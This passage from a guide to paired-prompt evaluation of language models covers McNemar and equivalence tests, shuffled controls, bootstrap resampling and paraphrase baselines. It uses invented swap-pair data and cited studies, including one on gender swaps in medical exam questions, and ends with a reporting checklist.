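| Neither disappears when the evaluator removes the instruction or option to abstain | The abstentions hid whatever preference the forced choice now shows | Report the results with and without the option |
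| Neither disappears when the evaluator scores the whole reply | The original count was a scoring error | Rescore the control and the real prompts by the same rule |

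## Scoring the controls and reporting the result

In an invented evaluation, a model answers 200 swap pairs. Each pair is about a red key and a blue key, and the locks differ from pair to pair. "Red" (A) is correct on the first prompt of every pair and "blue" (B) on the second. The correct colour comes first in half of the pairs.

| Pattern | Pairs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 130 | 260 |
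| "Red" to both | 50 | 50 |
| "Blue" to both | 10 | 10 |
| Both reversed | 4 | 0 |
| One right, one neither | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 326 |

Pair accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%. Single-prompt accuracy is 326 out of 400, or 81.5%. The correct pairs split almost evenly between the two sentence orders (66 and 64), so a preference for the first or second colour doesn't explain them.

### Bias and sensitivity in the same counts

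A model with no overall preference would say "red" twice about as often as it says "blue" twice. This model did the first in 50 pairs and the second in 10. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no results, measures how surprising that split would be if the two were equally likely. With b = 50 and c = 10,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 60 = 26.7

If the model had no preference, a value above 3.84 would occur in about 5% of evaluations, and one this large in about two in ten million. The formula leaves out pairs with two right or two reversed answers because each of those pairs contains one "red" and one "blue".

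*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this formula to compare prompt conditions and reports b/c as the size of the effect. Here b/c is 5, with a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 9.7. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it, which gives 25.4.

Both versions are approximations that need a fair number of pairs. When b and c together contain fewer than 25 pairs, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact test instead, which treats each of those pairs as a coin toss. Even in a large test, the choice between the approximate and exact tests can determine whether a borderline result is significant. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two models whose scores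 on 10,042 questions differed by 0.46 percentage points. The approximate test gave p = 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the exact test gave p = 0.054, just above it.

McNemar's test normally counts every pair with exactly one right answer, so the six pairs with a "neither" answer could belong on either side of the comparison. If the right answer was "blue" in all six, the counts become 50 and 16, and χ² is still 17.5.

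The same formula can test whether the model responds to the swap. A policy that ignores the difference between the prompts answers "red" then "blue" as often as "blue" then "red", whichever answer it prefers. This model gave the first order in 130 pairs and the second in 4, which gives χ² = 126²/134 = 118.5. The model therefore responds to the swap and also has an answer bias.

The counts also give rough estimates of the sensitivity and the bias. Leaving out the six "neither" pairs, the model chose "red" over "blue" by 180 to 14 on the first prompts and by 54 to 140 on the second. The log-odds are 2.6 and −1.0, so the sensitivity is 1.8 and the bias towards red is 0.8. These figures describe the whole set, and individual pairs may differ widely.

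### What word preference alone would score

The evaluator now shuffles the context of each pair ten times, as a control. The model answers "red" to 60% of the shuffled prompts, "blue" to 15%, and neither to 25%. If it answered the real prompts with the same preferences and ignored the difference between them, it would get a pair right with probability

0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9%

Rescaling to the two target answers gives 0.60/0.75 = 80% "red" and 20% "blue", so the expected pair accuracy becomes 0.80 × 0.20 = 16%. The next table shows both calculations for the other patterns.

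| Pattern | Observed | Expected, neither kept | Expected, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 130 | 18 | 32 |
| "Red" to both | 50 | 72 | 128 |
| "Blue" to both | 10 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Both reversed | 4 | 18 | 32 |
| At least one neither | 6 | 87.5 | 0 |

The rescaled column is the fairer comparison because the model answered "neither" to only 1.5% of the real prompts. It is also the stricter one. The observed 65% is far above both predictions, and above the 25% ceiling for any policy that ignores the difference. Word preference also predicts equal numbers of reversed and correct pairs, but we observed 4 reversed pairs and 130 correct ones.

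These predictions use averages over all pairs, which is safe only if the preference is similar in every pair. Suppose half of the pairs have locks that make the model say "red" every time, and in the other half it says "red" 60% of the time. The average is still 80%, but the expected pair accuracy is zero in the first half and 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% in the second, or 12% overall. In general, if m is the average preference for "red" among the two colours,

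average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − variance of p

so the pooled figure is too high whenever preferences differ. With "neither" answers kept, the error can go the other way. If half of the pairs give 80% "red" and 20% "blue", and the rest give 40%, 10% and 50% neither, the averages are the familiar 60%, 15% and 25%. The expected pair accuracy is then the average of 16% and 4%, which is 10% and not 9%.

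The evaluator should therefore multiply the two shares within each pair and average the products afterwards. A small number of shuffles makes these products too low, and with one shuffle per pair they are always zero, because a single answer can't be both "red" and "blue". The correction is to combine only different shuffles of the same pair. If K shuffles give "red" r times and "blue" t times, the estimate is

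r × t / [K(K − 1)]

For 6 "red" and 2 "blue" answers in 10 shuffles, this gives 12/90 = 13.3%, compared with 12% for the uncorrected product.

### When subtraction is invalid

A preference for "red" mostly makes the model get pairs wrong, and the model may otherwise have got some of the 50 pairs with "red" twice right. Subtracting the 16% from the 65% to report that the model understood 49% of the pairs would therefore be a mistake, since it assumes that word preference added 16 points to the real score.

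Subtraction fails even under a simple theory of guessing. Suppose the model knows the answers to a share k of the pairs and falls back on its word preference for the rest. Then

0.65 = k + (1 − k) × 0.16

and k is 58%, not 49%. The theory doesn't fit these counts well either. It predicts about 13 reversed pairs and 3 pairs with "blue" twice, whereas the model produced 4 and 10.

Subtracting a control's single-prompt accuracy is worse, because on shuffled prompts that accuracy depends only on how often the model answers "neither". The control's accuracy here is 37.5%, but it would be 50% if the model never answered "neither". The estimate of understanding would then fall by 12.5 points, even with the same results on the real prompts.

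Subtracting one score from another is valid when both use the same items and the same definition of a correct answer. For example, an evaluator can report how many points accuracy falls when the background is removed from items that still have a correct answer without it. This difference measures the effect of removing the background, not the share of answers that came from understanding.

### When a control finds no bias

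A non-significant test doesn't show that bias is absent. If the invented evaluation had only 20 pairs and the same proportions, the model would say "red" twice in five pairs and "blue" twice in one. The exact test would give p = 0.22, although the preference would still be 5 to 1. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about testing for differences between a model and its compressed version, where no difference is detectable if the evaluation is small enough.

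To support a claim that bias is negligible, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, usually made up of two one-sided tests. Let δ be the model's true accuracy on prompts where "red" is correct minus its true accuracy on prompts where "blue" is correct, and let m be the largest negligible difference. The evaluator tests the hypotheses δ ≤ −m and δ ≥ m separately, each at the 5% level. If both are rejected, the evaluator can conclude that δ lies between −m and m. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for δ lies entirely inside those limits.

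A second invented model also repeats a colour in 60 of 200 pairs, but it says "red" twice in 32 and "blue" twice in 28, and never answers "neither". McNemar's test finds no significant difference (χ² = 0.27). The estimated δ is (32 − 28)/200, or 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.9 points. The 90% interval runs from about −4.4 to 8.4 points, so the model passes with a margin of 10 points and fails with a margin of 5.

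The margin has to be fixed before the evaluator sees that interval, because otherwise the evaluator could always choose one that passes. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale partly on the grounds that 3 points is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. It also reports the results for margins of 5 and 7 points.

For paired prompts, the equivalence margin should be smaller than any bias that would change the conclusion. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) does not meet this standard. It sets both its margin and its threshold for a meaningful preference effect at 5 percentage points, and it acknowledges that a positive result is compatible with an effect at that threshold.

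A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. On *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, McNemar's test detected a difference between the languages for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed the equivalence test with a margin of 10. Passing shows that there is no meaningful difference only if 10 points is a sensible margin.

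It also helps to show that the equivalence test can fail. With 635 items and a margin of 5 points, *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found one system equivalent to GPT-5.2, while the best version of another passed only at a margin of 12. A third comparison, with Claude Opus 4.6, passed only at 7, so the paper describes the result as near-parity rather than a match.

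### How many pairs and shuffles are enough

The second invented model repeats a colour in 30% of pairs. At that rate, showing equivalence within 5 points takes at least 325 pairs, even if the observed difference is zero. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of passing when there is no bias needs about 1,030 pairs.

For the shuffled control, the number of pairs and the number of shuffles per pair both matter, but they are not interchangeable. Score each shuffled answer +1 for "red", −1 for "blue" and 0 for neither, so that the average is the share of "red" minus the share of "blue". With N pairs and K shuffles of each, the standard error of the overall average is

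√[(V_between + V_within / K) / N]

V_between is the variance of the preference across pairs, and V_within is the average variance among shuffles of one pair. The next table uses invented values of 0.25 and 0.50.

| Pairs | Shuffles per pair | Total runs | Smallest margin that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 10.1 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 5.9 points |
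| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.8 points |

The last column assumes that the measured average is exactly zero, so real results would usually need a wider margin. Even unlimited shuffles of 200 pairs couldn't establish equivalence within 5 points, because shuffling gives no information about pairs outside the set. Using 400 pairs with ten shuffles each does better with a fifth of the runs.

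Passing this test shows only that the average preference is small. In this invented example, the preference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs, so many pairs show a strong preference for one colour or the other, and these cancel in the average. A report should give the spread as well as the average.

### Resampling whole pairs

The bootstrap is a common way to obtain an interval for a score that has no simple formula, such as an expected pair accuracy computed pair by pair. For the 200 pairs, it works as follows:

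1. Draw 200 pairs at random with replacement, so that some occur more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep both answers of each drawn pair together, along with all its shuffles and other controls.
3. Recompute every score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of the results.

For the first invented model, this gives an interval of roughly 58% to 72% for pair accuracy. Drawing single prompts would separate many answers from their partners, so the evaluator couldn't compute pair accuracy.

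The problem is harder to see in single-prompt accuracy. A model that always says "red" scores exactly 50% on any set of whole pairs. Drawing 400 single prompts instead would produce an interval of about 45% to 55%, and all of that variation would come from splitting the pairs. In other data, where some pairs are easy and others hard, drawing single prompts can make the interval too narrow.

If several pairs share a template or a story, the evaluator should draw whole templates or stories rather than individual pairs. Kotawala found that 4 of 9 comparisons between neighbouring models on a leaderboard had too little data to resolve a gap of the observed size. The number rose to 6 when Kotawala treated questions on the same subject as related.

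The unit of resampling can even decide whether an effect appears to exist. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models whether they agreed with statements expressing stereotypes. They compared how often answers changed across different wordings and across identical calls, and found a difference of 4.25 percentage points. These are their 95% intervals:

| What they drew at random | Interval |
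|---|---|
| Each combination of model and statement | 0.97 to 7.47 |
| Statements, with all models kept together | 0.62 to 8.00 |
| Models, with all their statements kept together | −0.53 to 8.97 |
| Models and statements | −2.38 to 11.06 |

The first two intervals support a claim about these eight models, but the last two include zero, so the data don't support a claim about models in general.

### Comparing the swap with ordinary instability

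In the invented evaluation, exchanging the colours changed the answer in 140 of 200 pairs. Some of those answers might have changed anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt and can react to small edits that don't change its meaning. A confidence interval from one run per prompt doesn't account for either kind of variation, a limit that *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* acknowledges for its own results.

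The repeated-call baseline sends the identical prompt several times and counts how often the answer changes. It is worth running even at temperature zero, where a model is supposed to choose its most probable word every time. Gan and colleagues found that 6.3% of the answers at that setting still changed at least once in three identical calls.

The paraphrase baseline changes the wording but not the correct answer. In the keys example, the evaluator could replace "opens" with "unlocks" in the first two sentences of each prompt. This changes two words, the same number as the colour swap, and leaves both colours in place. Paraphrasing both prompts also shows whether one answer is less stable than the other.

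The two baselines need equal numbers of runs, because each extra run gives the answer another chance to change. Gan and colleagues found that 17.1% of answers changed at least once across five wordings, but comparing that with three identical calls would exaggerate the effect of wording. When they took three wordings at a time from the items that also had repeated calls, an average of 10.5% of answers changed, compared with 6.3% across three identical calls.

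If the harmless paraphrases changed 24 of the 200 answers to the first prompts in the invented evaluation, ordinary instability would be a poor explanation for the 140 changes under the swap, but it could easily explain the four reversed pairs. Those four pairs therefore wouldn't be good evidence that the model ever uses the facts backwards.

### The medical questions

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this comparison can matter for medical questions. The researchers took 919 multiple-choice questions from the medical exam dataset MedQA, each describing a patient and asking for a diagnosis. They left out cases in which the patient's gender was medically relevant, then swapped every gendered term, such as "he" for "she", and counted how often the model's answer changed.

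Here the correct answer stays the same, so any change in the model's answer is unwanted, unlike in a swap pair. For the baseline, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each question, changing about the same share of tokens as the gender swap. They tested two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, one built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-70B.

| Model | Changed after gender swap | Changed after paraphrase | One-sided p |
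|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The gender swap changed 14.9% of the 8B model's answers, but paraphrasing changed nearly as many, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of serious sensitivity to gender. The larger model changed its answers more often after the gender swap than after the paraphrase, by 1.4 percentage points, or about 13 questions. The p-values come from 10,000 bootstrap samples that kept each original question together with its two edited versions.

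Yang and colleagues interpret results like the 8B model's as a failure to distinguish the effect of gender from the baseline. They point out that a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline that the gender swap has to exceed. The result doesn't show that gender has no effect, which would require an equivalence test.

Matching the size of the edits mattered. In a separate experiment with 100 medical cases, increasing the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60% raised the share of changed answers from 6% to 14% on one question. A control paraphrase that changed more tokens than the edit being tested would therefore hide the edit's effect, and one that changed fewer would exaggerate it.

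The researchers also compared edits with repeated calls on the same 100 cases, and the edit changed answers more in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, they couldn't distinguish the edit's effect from that of a paraphrase of similar size. Repeated calls alone are therefore too weak a baseline, although the two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for some of the gap.

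A baseline this strict might hide every effect, so Yang and colleagues checked it with a question whose correct answer was certain to change. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The model's answer changed in 87% of cases for an 8B model and 96% for a 70B model, far above the paraphrase baseline. The keys evaluation could include a similar check by asking "Which colour comes first in the text?" The correct answer changes with the swap, but the model can find it without connecting a key to a lock.

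Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave models short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for the person's profession. Changing the person's gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline, because most of the log-odds were too far from zero for the shift to change the answer. Two edits can change the same number of answers even if only one consistently shifts the model towards a particular answer, so an evaluator with access to probabilities should also report the signed change in log-odds.

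### Reporting checklist

A reader should be able to repeat the evaluation and recompute the scores from the following details:

- The prompts: the full text of both prompts in every pair, including the characters just before the answer, with the model version, client, temperature and reasoning setting.
- Word counts: the counts for both prompts before and after tokenization, and any word or token that doesn't match.
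- The position map: where each target answer and distractor stands in each prompt, and how simple rules such as "name the first colour" score on the set.
- The shuffle method: whether words, tokens or sentences moved, what happened to capitals and punctuation, the number of shuffles per pair, and the random seed.
- All response categories: the five patterns in the first table above, and separate counts of A, B and neither for every prompt type and control. Gan and colleagues treat an abstention as missing and never as an unbiased answer. If a score leaves such responses out, their number belongs next to it.
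- Results by order: 130 correct pairs could be 66 and 64, or 95 and 35, and the second split would suggest that position matters.
- Exclusions: which pairs the evaluator dropped, why, whether the decision came before or after seeing the answers, and the scores with those pairs included.
- The statistical choices: the equivalence margin and the date it was fixed, the unit of resampling, and the number of repeated calls and paraphrases.
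- The raw answers: one row per response, with a label that links it to its pair and condition. *The Deterministic Horizon* kept individual results for each condition without linking them across conditions, which ruled out McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* released the scores of all 19 models on every pair, so anyone can recompute its figures without running a model.
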